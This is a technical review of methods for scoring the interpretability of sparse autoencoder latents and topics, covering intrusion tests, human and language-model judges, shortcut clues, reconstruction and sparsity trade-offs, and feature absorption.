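1. Sort the passages on which the latent is active by activation strength and divide them into ten groups of equal size, called activation deciles. Choose one decile at random and draw four passages from it, each 32 tokens long.
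2. Draw an intruder from passages that activate other latents but not this one.
3. Highlight the active tokens in the four passages. In the intruder, highlight random tokens, using the average number from the other passages, rounded down.
4. Show the five passages as a numbered list and ask the judge which one is the intruder.

For a latent that responds to people or things leaving, an item could look like this, with invented and much shorter passages:

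1. She **walked out** before the vote
2. The last ferry had **left** by noon
3. Add the onions **and** stir for a minute
4. He **quit** in March to travel
5. They **departed** for Lisbon at dawn

Without the random highlight in the third passage, a judge could identify it as the intruder before reading anything. The rule that the intruder must activate other latents matters less than the similar rule for words. These autoencoders select 32 latents for every token, so practically any passage satisfies this rule.

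The latent's score is its intrusion accuracy averaged over the deciles, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. This is stricter than the 2009 test, in which judges saw only a topic's five most probable words.

### Leaving out the explanation

Most methods for scoring latents begin with a language model that reads passages where the latent is active and writes an explanation. A second language model then uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active. In detection, it predicts whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it is given a passage with highlighted tokens and predicts whether the latent is active on them. Both take less compute than the method Cunningham and colleagues used, which predicts the latent's activation strength on every token.

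Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, had Llama 3.1 70B explain each latent from 40 passages, four from each of ten levels of activation strength. They tested each explanation on 50 other passages that activated the latent and 50 that did not, so guessing would be right half the time. For an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 80.5% on fuzzing and 75.8% on detection. Other papers, such as *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), report an F1 score instead.

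Paulo and Belrose wanted a test without explanations because a low score can result from a problem with either the latent or the explanation. Suppose a latent is active on "but" when a review turns from praise to criticism, and the explanation is "conjunctions". The scoring model will wrongly predict that the latent is active on every "and" and "or", and the latent will get a low score even though a person could easily see the pattern. The prompt and the choice of passages can also change the explanation, and therefore the score. An intrusion test avoids these problems, but it doesn't produce a label, so anyone who wants to search a dictionary by topic still needs explanations.

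### How well did people and language models do?

Paulo and Belrose trained four SAEs on the outputs of different layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and tested about 14 latents from each. Human accuracy was 65% overall and 78% on the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

The scores of individual latents are rough because people answered only about 10 to 20 questions for each. With 15 questions and a true accuracy of 65%, chance typically moves a latent's score by about 12 percentage points. The overall average is more reliable, but the judges had designed the test and were used to reading latents, so people without that experience might do worse.

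Five language models took the same test, with 100 questions per latent:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged only 27% accuracy, so its low scores reflect its weakness as a judge more than the quality of the latents. The other four models' scores correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.91, more strongly than any of them did with people's scores. Part of this difference probably arises because people answered fewer questions.

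Most latents got a higher score from people than from Claude. Paulo and Belrose consider this good news, because it suggests that language models don't succeed by using complicated patterns that people can't see. Topics full of specialised words had raised that concern, because a language model may know those words better than most readers do.

Agreement between people is harder to assess. On 40 latents, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, but each latent had only three to five questions. If the latents' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and the two people answered different questions, chance variation should limit the correlation to about 0.6. They may have answered the same questions, in which case they agreed partly because some questions were easy or hard for both. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's scores and 0.69 with the other's.

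Paulo and Belrose also compared the explanation-based scores with human intrusion accuracy:

| Score | Correlation with human intrusion accuracy | Does the judge see highlighted tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, language model | 0.84 | yes |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | yes |
| Detection | 0.50 | no |

With 56 latents, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.74 to 0.90 for intrusion and 0.27 to 0.67 for detection. The comparison favours the language model's intrusion score because people did the same task. If people had judged explanations instead, fuzzing and detection might have outperformed it. Fuzzing probably agrees better with intrusion than detection does because fuzzing and intrusion both depend on which tokens are active. In detection, a passage counts as active if the latent activates on any of its tokens.

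### What do weak activations mean?

When all four passages come from one decile, the test measures how readable the latent is at that activation strength. Accuracy was up to 20% higher on the strongest decile than on the weakest, but it was well above chance even on the weakest. For the most readable latents, accuracy stayed above 75% on the low deciles too. Tests that use only the strongest examples will therefore overestimate how readable a typical latent is across its whole range, though its weak activations are not just noise.

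A variant of the test can show whether a latent's meaning changes with its activation strength. All five passages activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different decile of activation strength than the other four. If the latent only indicates whether a concept is present, the passages should all look alike and accuracy should be near chance, which is 20%. The strength could instead measure the degree of the concept. For example, Yun and colleagues' direction for adjectives was stronger on "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling" than on "smooth" and "electronic". If so, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones, and accuracy should be the same whether the intruder is the strong passage or the weak one.

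Neither prediction held for the latents as a whole. When one passage came from the lowest decile and four came from the highest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time. When it had to find a strong passage among four weak ones, its accuracy was about 13%, below chance. With four weak passages, it almost never beat chance, whichever decile the intruder came from.

Weak intruders are easier to find, perhaps because strong activations have more in common. For Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent, 98% of strong activations were on Arabic script, but only 25% of the weakest were. Four strong passages would therefore all be in Arabic about 92% of the time, and a weak intruder would stand out in three cases out of four. Four weak passages may have little in common, and a strong intruder may be the clearest example of whatever they share. A judge looking for the worst fit would then tend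 to choose a weak passage, which could explain the 13% accuracy.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be both binary and devoted to a single concept, because accuracy was too far above chance for many pairs of deciles. They also found no clear evidence of latents that measure degree, although a few such latents could be hidden in the average. People did not take this version of the test, so the low accuracies with weak passages may partly come from Llama's limitations.

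### Two choices instead of five

Vision researchers had already used a similar test on the units of image-recognition networks. Borowski and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and others later ran it on larger vision models. As Paulo and Belrose describe it, people see pairs of images and have to tell which one strongly activates a unit. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so 80% accuracy is less impressive than on a five-item test.

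This task inspired example embedding scoring, in which a small embedding model replaces the judge. Let $\mathbf{e}_i^+$ be the embeddings of $N$ passages on which the latent is active, and $\mathbf{e}_i^-$ those of $N$ passages on which it is not. The method measures how much more similar a new passage $\mathbf{q}$ is to the active group than to the inactive one:

$$s(\mathbf{q})=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{e}_i^+)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{e}_i^-)\right)$$

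If a new passage has an average cosine similarity of 0.42 with the active passages and 0.30 with the inactive ones, $s$ is 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12. A latent's final score is the probability that an active passage gets a higher $s$ than an inactive one, where 0.5 is chance.

Embedding scores correlated with human intrusion accuracy at only 0.48. The embedding model, which has just 22 million parameters, represents the passage as a whole and probably doesn't give the highlighted tokens special weight. If a latent is active on "but", its passages may be about football, chemistry and mortgages, and their embeddings will not be close together. The score agreed best with detection (0.58), which doesn't use highlights either. It also distinguished poorly between deciles, with results close to 0.5 for all but the strongest, which reached 0.64 to 0.70. Paulo and Belrose still consider the method promising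 because it is fast.

A language model can also be the judge in a two-choice test. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 reads ten passages for latent A and ten for latent B, then decides which latent a new passage belongs to. The ten passages for each latent can be the ones that activate it most strongly or one from each tenth of its activation range.

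An unreadable latent can score well on this test if its partner is readable. If A is active only on Arabic script and B on unrelated English passages, the judge will assign every Arabic passage to A and everything else to B, and will always be right, even though B has no theme. If half the latents are perfectly readable and the rest are unreadable, three quarters of random pairs contain at least one readable latent, and average accuracy is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 87.5%. The same latents would average 60% on the five-passage test.

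### Can the highlights give the intruder away?

Random highlights hide the intruder only if they look like real ones. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) checked this on Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which take the place of tokens. Their windows were 33 residues long, centered on the latent's strongest activation.

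In such windows, the middle residue is always highlighted in the genuine examples but rarely in an intruder with random highlights. A program given only the highlight positions found the intruder 80% of the time. Jedryszek and Crook therefore copied each intruder's highlights from another window of the latent being tested. The program's accuracy then fell to 20.4%, very close to chance.

A smaller clue remained in the number of highlights. The language model judging these items was right 48% of the time when the intruder's highlight count differed most from the others, and 32% of the time otherwise. This clue raised the model's average accuracy by about three percentage points.

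Paulo and Belrose also used random highlights, but they don't say where in a passage the active tokens fall, so we can't tell whether their judges could have used the same clue. Rounding down also gives the intruder, on average, slightly fewer highlights than the other passages.

Fuzzing can have the same problem. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines stored test items for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small from Neuronpedia, a website with explanations and scores for latents. The active passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, while the inactive ones almost never have a highlight in the middle. A rule that checks only whether the ninth token is highlighted had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages) of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for language models that had read the explanations. The models evidently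 did not make full use of this clue, but a high score on these items is weak evidence for an explanation when a rule that ignores the explanation can score higher.

### What did the test find in a protein model?

Jedryszek and Crook tested 141 latents, all active fairly rarely, from a dictionary of 2,048 trained on a middle layer of Boltz-1. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 24 to 54 questions per latent and was right 34.3% of the time on average.

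The number of latents that count as readable depends heavily on the threshold. The judge did significantly better than chance on 61 of the 141 latents, where guessing alone would produce about seven at most. But with 42 questions per latent, the judge needs only 14 right answers, or 33%, to reach significance. Jedryszek and Crook required at least 50% accuracy, which only 17 latents reached.

Even these 17 latents may have passed because Claude could spot the intruder from the highlighted amino acids alone. A rule that compared only those amino acids was right 36.3% of the time, slightly more often than Claude, and 16 of the 17 latents also reached 50% with it. In the 150 questions where the most common highlighted amino acid was the same in the intruder as in the other windows, Claude's accuracy fell to 15.3%, no better than guessing. The prompt's instruction to start from the identity of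 the amino acids probably made Claude rely on them more.

A latent that consistently responds to one amino acid is interpretable, but it may not represent anything about the protein's structure or function. To check this separately, Jedryszek and Crook had Claude describe each of the 17 latents and compared the descriptions with databases and computed structures. All the claims about amino acids held up, as did 11 of the 16 testable claims about context. One latent was active only on the amino acid histidine, and about half of these histidines were in His-Arg-Asp, a short sequence found in many kinase enzymes. That is 114 times the share among all histidines. Another latent failed the intrusion test with a score of 42%, but among the two amino acids that bind zinc, it was active about six times as often at known zinc-binding sites as elsewhere.

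Jedryszek and Crook recommend testing for context directly by using intruders with the same highlighted amino acids. A similar test for text could use the word "left". If a latent seems to represent leaving, the intruder could be a passage about a left hand, with "left" highlighted. A random highlight would usually fall on a different word, so the judge could find the intruder without considering which sense the latent responds to.

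The language model's settings can matter as much as the items. On 20 latents already known to respond to a particular amino acid, Claude's accuracy was 17% when it could write only 16 tokens per answer and 97% when it could write 512. With the shorter limit, it ran out of tokens before giving a usable answer, so readable latents looked unreadable. Jedryszek and Crook discovered this only because they had included latents with a known meaning. Accuracy also rose from 28% when the intruder came first in the list to 40% when it came last.

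The whole test took 5,640 questions and cost $28.76. A simple filter would have reduced the number of latents to judge by keeping only those for which at least half of the active residues were the same amino acid. Of the 25 such latents, 14 passed the test. But Claude, the judge, mainly looked at amino acids, so this filter may be better at predicting what the judge notices than what a biologist would find meaningful.

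### Testing parts of the weights

Latents represent patterns in a model's activations. Some researchers instead split the model's weights, the numbers that determine how one set of activations produces the next, into simple components and look for the text where each component matters. Intrusion tests also work for these components, because the tests need only a set of passages and a rule for when a component is active.

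*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) used a method called VPD to split a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into components. VPD estimates how important each component is for the model's output on each token, from 0 to 1. With importance values below 0.1 ignored, the components scored much better with a language-model judge, and about as well as the latents of transcoders, networks similar to SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. Transcoders trained to preserve the whole model's output, rather than each layer's output, scored worse.

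Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, got much lower scores for VPD on larger models. They compared it with their own method, ASPD, which learns weight components together with features of the activations. A language model judged 200 components per method, and guessing would again be right 20% of the time:

| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
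| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57% | 22% |

Ignoring small importance values did not raise VPD's accuracy much above chance on the two larger models. This doesn't necessarily mean that VPD fails on large models. Cao and colleagues applied it to only one weight matrix in each model, a different one each time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues divided up a whole network. Cao and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method.

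Redundant components can all be equally readable, so Cao and colleagues separately measured how often components were active on the same tokens. The overlap between two components is the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The average overlap was 0.44 for VPD on Gemma and 0.03 for ASPD. VPD's high overlap may have made its intrusion test harder, since a passage from another component could resemble those from the component being tested.

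## Does better reconstruction make latents less interpretable?

It depends on how the reconstruction improved. Activating more latents per token lowers reconstruction error but usually makes the latents harder to explain. Larger dictionaries have tended to improve both reconstruction and interpretability. With dictionary size and sparsity held fixed, better reconstruction has come with higher interpretability scores in one comparison and lower scores in another. Language models produced nearly all of these scores, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how interpretable the latents are to people.

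### From likelihood to reconstruction error

Chang and colleagues compared held-out likelihood with human judgments and found that the better-fitting topic model could be less interpretable. For an SAE, reconstruction error corresponds to held-out likelihood, and dictionary size to the number of topics.

Another common measure of fit is even closer to likelihood. Researchers run the language model on text, replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and check how much worse the model predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs, report this as the loss recovered:

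$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace them. If these are 3.0, 3.1 and 8.0, the SAE recovers (3.1 − 8.0)/(3.0 − 8.0), or 98% of the loss. Since this loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure is a rescaled version of the language model's likelihood, not the SAE's.

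Sparsity has no direct counterpart in the 2009 experiment. LDA's Dirichlet parameters influence how evenly a document is spread over the topics, but no setting fixes how many topics a document may use. With an SAE, researchers control how many latents are active on a token, either directly or through a sparsity penalty. They call the average number $L_0$, which equals $k$ in a TopK autoencoder.

A higher $L_0$ gives the reconstruction more terms, so it can get closer to the original activation, but it can also make latents harder to interpret because each is active more often. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the average latent is active on one token in 328 if $L_0$ is 50, and on one token in 20 if $L_0$ is 820. A latent active that often is unlikely to represent anything as specific as Arabic script.

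A fair comparison therefore has to hold both size and sparsity fixed. Suppose that three training methods each produce a dictionary of 16,384 latents. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Method | $L_0$ at first | Error | Interpretability | Error at $L_0$ = 80 | Interpretability at $L_0$ = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.30 | 84% | 0.19 | 81% |
| B | 80 | 0.22 | 79% | 0.22 | 79% |
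| C | 200 | 0.14 | 75% | 0.26 | 77% |

The apparent trade-off between reconstruction and interpretability mostly reflects differences in sparsity. In the original comparison, C has the lowest error and the lowest interpretability, and A has the highest of both. When all three have an $L_0$ of 80, the ranking by error flips, and A has the lowest error and the highest interpretability.

Dictionary size can mislead in the same way, because at a given $L_0$ the average latent in a larger dictionary is active on fewer tokens. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with an $L_0$ of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still give no insight into the model. Such a dictionary would be like word vectors with one dimension for every word.

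### Size and sparsity have different effects

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs using seven methods, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of Pythia-160M, a small research model. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with $L_0$ between 20 and 1,000. They trained each one on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

Karvonen and colleagues scored interpretability with a version of detection, using GPT-4o mini as explainer and judge and 14 test passages for each latent. Two passages contained very strong activations, two were drawn with a probability that depended on activation strength, and ten were random. If none of the random passages activate the latent, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right 71% of the time, so a score of 84% is less than halfway from this baseline to a perfect score.

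Larger dictionaries generally had higher interpretability scores and recovered more of the loss, regardless of training method. In the 2009 topic-model result, by contrast, accuracy on intrusion items tended to fall as topics were added and likelihood improved. One possible reason for the difference is that SAEs start with far too few latents for everything the model represents, so a larger dictionary can give separate latents to concepts that had shared one. Splitting a topic that is already readable, however, may only make it narrower.

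Sparsity had the opposite effect. Lowering $L_0$ often improved interpretability but worsened reconstruction, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest an $L_0$ of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. Pooling all 200 SAEs could therefore show a positive or a negative correlation between reconstruction and interpretability, depending on how much the SAEs differed in size and in sparsity.

The gains from size came with worse feature absorption for nearly every method, a problem that scores for single latents may not reflect. In feature absorption, a general latent stays inactive on some of the cases it should cover because more specific latents activate instead. For example, a latent for words that begin with S might be active on 95% of them and inactive on an arbitrary 5%. A larger dictionary can therefore have more readable latents but represent some general concepts less reliably.

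Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on three language models, using five methods and six values of $L_0$ from about 50 to 820. Interpretability scores were highest at low $L_0$ and gradually declined as it rose. The loss recovered was high throughout and approached its ceiling, so towards the dense end the SAEs became less interpretable with very little improvement in fit.

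Part of that decline may come from the SAEBench test used to measure it. Wang and colleagues used 21-token passages and counted a passage as active if the latent exceeded 1% of its maximum strength anywhere in it. If we ignore this threshold and assume that activations occur independently, the average latent would be active in 6% of random passages at an $L_0$ of 50 and in 66% at 820. A judge who always answered "inactive" would then score 67% and 24%, respectively. Real activations cluster, so these figures are rough, but the proportion of active passages clearly changes with sparsity.

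That study was mainly about steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a latent's direction to its activations. Its results show how much a correlation can change when SAEs are matched on $L_0$. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering performance was 0.30 across all 90 SAEs, but it averaged 0.17 among SAEs with the same $L_0$, with a confidence interval that included zero.

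Larger dictionaries don't always fit better, either. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), the test error of SAEs for image models fell with dictionary size on COCO, a varied collection of photographs, but rose for two of the three methods on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. In *Med-SegLens* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical images, the researchers tried three dictionary sizes and preferred the middle one. They considered the smallest dictionary's latents too broad, while the largest split concepts into fragments and had many latents that were never active. This fits the idea that readability peaks at some size, but they compared the sizes on reconstruction and activity statistics, not on an interpretability score.

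### Better fit at the same size and sparsity

Developers of new SAEs mostly try to reduce the error at a given sparsity, so it matters whether this also makes latents more readable. Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs with transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and introduced a version called a skip transcoder:

$$f(\mathbf{x})=\mathbf{W}_2\,\text{TopK}(\mathbf{W}_1\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_1)+\mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_2$$

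The first term is an ordinary transcoder with $k$ active latents. The skip term, $\mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}\mathbf{x}$, bypasses the latents and approximates the linear part of the layer's computation. This improves the fit without activating more latents.

The table shows results for Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents in every dictionary. The loss increase is how much worse the model predicts text when the dictionary's output replaces the layer's own, so lower is better. Fuzzing and detection scores are averages over about 500 latents.

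| Dictionary | $k$ | Loss increase | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 32 | 1.10% | 74.6% | 70.2% |
| SAE | 64 | 0.79% | 71.8% | 67.2% |
| Transcoder | 32 | 1.23% | 85.4% | 78.7% |
| Transcoder | 64 | 1.46% | 83.7% | 77.5% |
| Skip transcoder | 32 | 0.73% | 86.4% | 80.9% |
| Skip transcoder | 64 | 0.59% | 86.9% | 81.1% |

For the SAE, doubling $k$ improved the fit but lowered the fuzzing and detection scores by about three percentage points each. Half of the test passages were always active, so a change in that proportion can't explain the drop. A third score, the correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths, rose slightly from 0.28 to 0.30, but it covers only 50 latents. For the skip transcoder, doubling $k$ improved the fit and left fuzzing and detection almost unchanged. So even when better reconstruction comes from reducing sparsity, it doesn't always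 lower interpretability scores, at least between 32 and 64 active latents.

The skip connection is a counterexample to a general trade-off between reconstruction and interpretability. With 32 active latents, it reduced the loss increase from 1.23% to 0.73%, and both interpretability scores rose slightly. If the scores of single latents have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, chance could shift the difference between two averages by about 1.5 points in either direction. The one-point gain in fuzzing could therefore be due to chance, but a substantial loss of interpretability is unlikely.

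This is a counterexample for the latents only. The skip matrix is part of the dictionary's output, but the fuzzing score doesn't cover it, and Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to future work. Someone who wants to understand everything the layer does has readable latents plus a large unexplained matrix, which may or may not be an improvement.

Skip transcoders also beat SAEs on both fit and interpretability in three larger models, with fuzzing scores 4 to 11 percentage points higher. This doesn't show that better fit made them more interpretable, because the plain transcoder with 32 active latents in the table fits slightly worse than the SAE but has a fuzzing score 11 points higher. Interpretability seems to depend more here on what the dictionary has to predict than on how well it predicts it.

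*MetaSAEs* (2026), by contrast, found a small trade-off between reconstruction and interpretability. It compared an ordinary SAE with one trained with a penalty that discourages latents from being decomposable into simpler ones. The penalty raised the average fuzzing score from 0.230 to 0.248, but it also raised the squared reconstruction error by 9.3% and the loss increase from 2.5% to 3.1%. Sparsity can't explain this trade-off because both SAEs had an $L_0$ of 64. Only 51.6% of the paired latents scored higher with the penalty, so the average improved without most latents getting clearly better.

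### How well can the scores detect a relation?

If a study finds no relation between fit and interpretability, the interpretability score may simply be too imprecise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The interpretability score had a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The smallest difference between two single runs that one can trust at the 95% level is

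$$|\Delta|^*=t_{0.025,4}\cdot s\sqrt{2}\approx 3.93\,s$$

which comes to 0.016 for $s$ = 0.004. The $t$ value is large because the estimate of $s$ rests on only five runs.

Training adds further variation. Chanin also trained four variants of one type of SAE, changing a single setting and using three random seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Those seven included four measures of reconstruction but not the interpretability score. A real relation between reconstruction and interpretability could therefore easily go unnoticed among similar SAEs. In the transcoder comparison, the plain transcoder's reconstruction got worse when $k$ doubled, although more active latents should have improved it. Variation between training runs might also explain this.

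Most interpretability scores are unweighted averages over randomly chosen latents, but reconstruction depends much more on some latents than on others. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call a latent's average share of the total activation its dominance. They examined more than 600 SAEs, and in a typical one, with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8% of the activation on each input.

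To test interpretability, Zhang and Wang gave a language model a latent's description and three passages with low, medium and high activation. The model had to rank the passages by activation, which random guessing would get right one time in six. Accuracy averaged 61.8% for the quarter of latents with the highest dominance and 64.1% for the rest. This gap appeared in about two thirds of the SAEs, but two of the seven training methods didn't show it on average.

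The gap is too small to change most comparisons. If the dominant quarter of latents supplied 70% of the activation, weighting latents by their contribution would lower the average only from 63.5% to 62.5%. It may matter more that sparser SAEs tended to concentrate more of the activation in a few dominant latents. For GPT-2 small, this was true of 17 out of 18 combinations of size and training method. Zhang and Wang therefore leave open whether stronger sparsity separates concepts, or mainly suppresses minor latents and leaves more of the activation to the dominant ones. An average over random latents would hardly show the difference.

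### What human judges could add

The closest human evidence about scale comes from vision research and concerns a network's own units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the two-choice image task and found that larger vision models and larger training sets did not make units easier for people to interpret. This suggests that interpretability does not automatically improve as models become more capable. It doesn't answer the question about SAEs, because the study did not test reconstruction accuracy.

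Paulo and Belrose later ran intrusion tests on SAE latents with human judges, but all their dictionaries had 32 active latents per token, so their results can't show how human accuracy changes with sparsity. Automated detection scores agreed only moderately with human intrusion accuracy, which is why the automated scores need a check.

A human version of the 2009 experiment would have people take the intrusion test on dictionaries that differ in one setting at a time. It would need more judgments than the roughly 560 to 1,120 that Paulo and Belrose collected over four SAEs. At an accuracy of around 65%, a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two dictionaries takes about 1,900 judgments per dictionary, if each judgment is about a different latent. With five judgments per latent, it takes about 4,000 per dictionary, assuming that the latents' true accuracies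 have a standard deviation of 25 points. Testing many latents once is therefore a more efficient way to compare dictionaries than testing fewer latents repeatedly.

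## What does a good intrusion score leave unproven?

A good intrusion score means judges can see what a dimension's top words or active passages have in common. The dimension may still fit many of its texts badly, miss cases it seems to cover, reflect patterns that an untrained model would also produce, or be no help with a real task. Topic-model researchers encountered several of these problems first, and studies of transformer latents have since measured some of them.

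### Does a readable dimension fit its texts?

Bhatia and colleagues compared five models. The clustering model they built had the best coherence score, but people found its topics hard to match to documents. The table shows the results on Associated Press articles, with the average rating people gave to a document's most probable topic in the last column.

| Model | NPMI | Judges found the planted topic | Rating of the top topic (0–3) |
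|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.16 | 84% | 1.26 |
| CTM | 0.07 | 64% | 0.96 |
| HCA (LDA adapted to repeated words) | 0.14 | 60% | 0.95 |
| NTM (a neural model) | 0.10 | 26% | 0.36 |
| Word clusters | 0.18 | 39% | 0.41 |

The rank correlation between NPMI and the share of planted topics found is zero. The comparison covers only five models, and Bhatia and colleagues designed the clusters to fail on documents. Without the clusters, the correlation rises only to 0.4. CTM had the lowest NPMI but came second with the judges.

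Lund and colleagues asked people to match topics to single words and found a similar gap between the quality of topics and the quality of their assignments. People agreed with Anchor Words' assignments far more often than with LDA's, although the two methods produce word lists of roughly similar quality. CopulaLDA, designed to keep topics consistent within each sentence, did slightly worse than LDA.

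Lund and colleagues also looked for a formula that predicts this agreement. The best one is the share of neighbouring words that have the same topic:

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\mathbb{1}(z_i=z_{i+1})$$

Here $z_i$ is the topic of word $i$ and $n$ is the number of words. The formula explained 70% to 91% of the variation between models, far more than coherence did. But a model that gives every word the same topic gets a perfect score, so Lund and colleagues recommend using the formula only alongside other measures. A high score would also be a poor goal for latents, since a latent for closing brackets should be active on one token and inactive on the next.

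The two human tasks are easier to adapt to latents than the formula. The following test is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Draw a passage at random and highlight one token.
2. List the descriptions of the three latents that are most active on that token.
3. Add the description of a latent that is inactive on the whole passage but active on other texts.
4. Ask the judge which description does not fit.

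A judge who guessed would be right 25% of the time. The passage has to be long enough to include whatever made the latents active. Bhatia and colleagues showed only the first three sentences of each document unless a judge asked for more, and some judges rejected topics that fitted a later part of the document. A wrong description of a latent would also lower the score, so a second version could show example passages for each latent instead of descriptions.

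As with intruder words, the difficulty depends on how closely the inactive latent is related to the other three. If its description is close to one of theirs and judges often think it fits, the latent may be missing cases it should cover.

Girrbach and Akata ran a similar test, in which a language model checked topics against documents. But their topics were merged groups of latents, so we can't infer from the result how well single latents would do.

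### Can readable latents overlap or leave gaps?

Topic diversity and topic word mixing detect nearly identical topics. The related problem in SAEs is feature splitting, in which one latent of a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". Both are easy to read, and they aren't exact copies. A person might want one latent for the letter or two, depending on the purpose. But splitting means the number of readable latents can exceed the number of concepts a person would list.

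Feature absorption, where a general latent stays inactive because a specific one takes over, is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied it with a task that has clear right answers, naming the first letter of a word. One latent in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B seemed to represent words that begin with S, and it identified them with an F1 score of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", where another latent, which responds to variants of that word, was active instead.

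The penalty on activation strengths explains why training produces this. Suppose that "begins with S" and "short" are two directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. An SAE can give each its own latent, or it can build the S direction into the latent for "short":

| Word | Strengths with separate latents | Total | Strengths with absorption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | S: 1 | 1 | S: 1 | 1 |
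| "short" | S: 1, "short": 1 | 2 | "short": 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both solutions rebuild the activations perfectly, but absorption has a lower penalty. In a simulation by Chanin and colleagues, the general property was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%. The SAE recovered both properties when they were independent, but absorption appeared when the specific property occurred only together with the general one. At these frequencies, absorption lowers the average penalty for the two latents from 0.30 to about 0.27.

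Chanin and colleagues also checked that the "short" latent had taken over the other latent's function in the real model. Setting its strength to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer "S". The effect disappeared when they removed the S direction from the latent and repeated the experiment.

Both latents would probably pass an intrusion test. One latent's passages would highlight words that begin with S, and the other's would highlight "short". The test draws its genuine examples only from text that activates the latent, so it can show that the latent activates on the wrong things but not that it fails to activate where it should.

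Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of published ones, had some absorption. None identified first letters as well as a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations using labelled examples. SAEs with few active latents per token tended to have precise first-letter latents that missed many words, while those with many active latents had the opposite problem. Changing an SAE's size or sparsity therefore doesn't seem to be enough to solve absorption.

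A dictionary can also lack latents for most of what it should represent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The most common direction was active in about one input in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They trained four types of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

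With these frequencies, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data without finding the other directions. An intrusion test on its latents would not reveal any it missed. The simulation activates each direction independently, but real concepts occur together, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

### Would an untrained model have equally readable latents?

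Bhatia and colleagues tested word clusters for a collection of Associated Press articles, but the clusters came from vectors trained on Google News. Any collection with the same vocabulary would have produced the same clusters, even if its documents used the words differently. The clusters' coherence was therefore not evidence about the themes of the Associated Press articles.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked a similar question about latents. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions of the same models with random weights:

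- the weights from before training began
- random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input)

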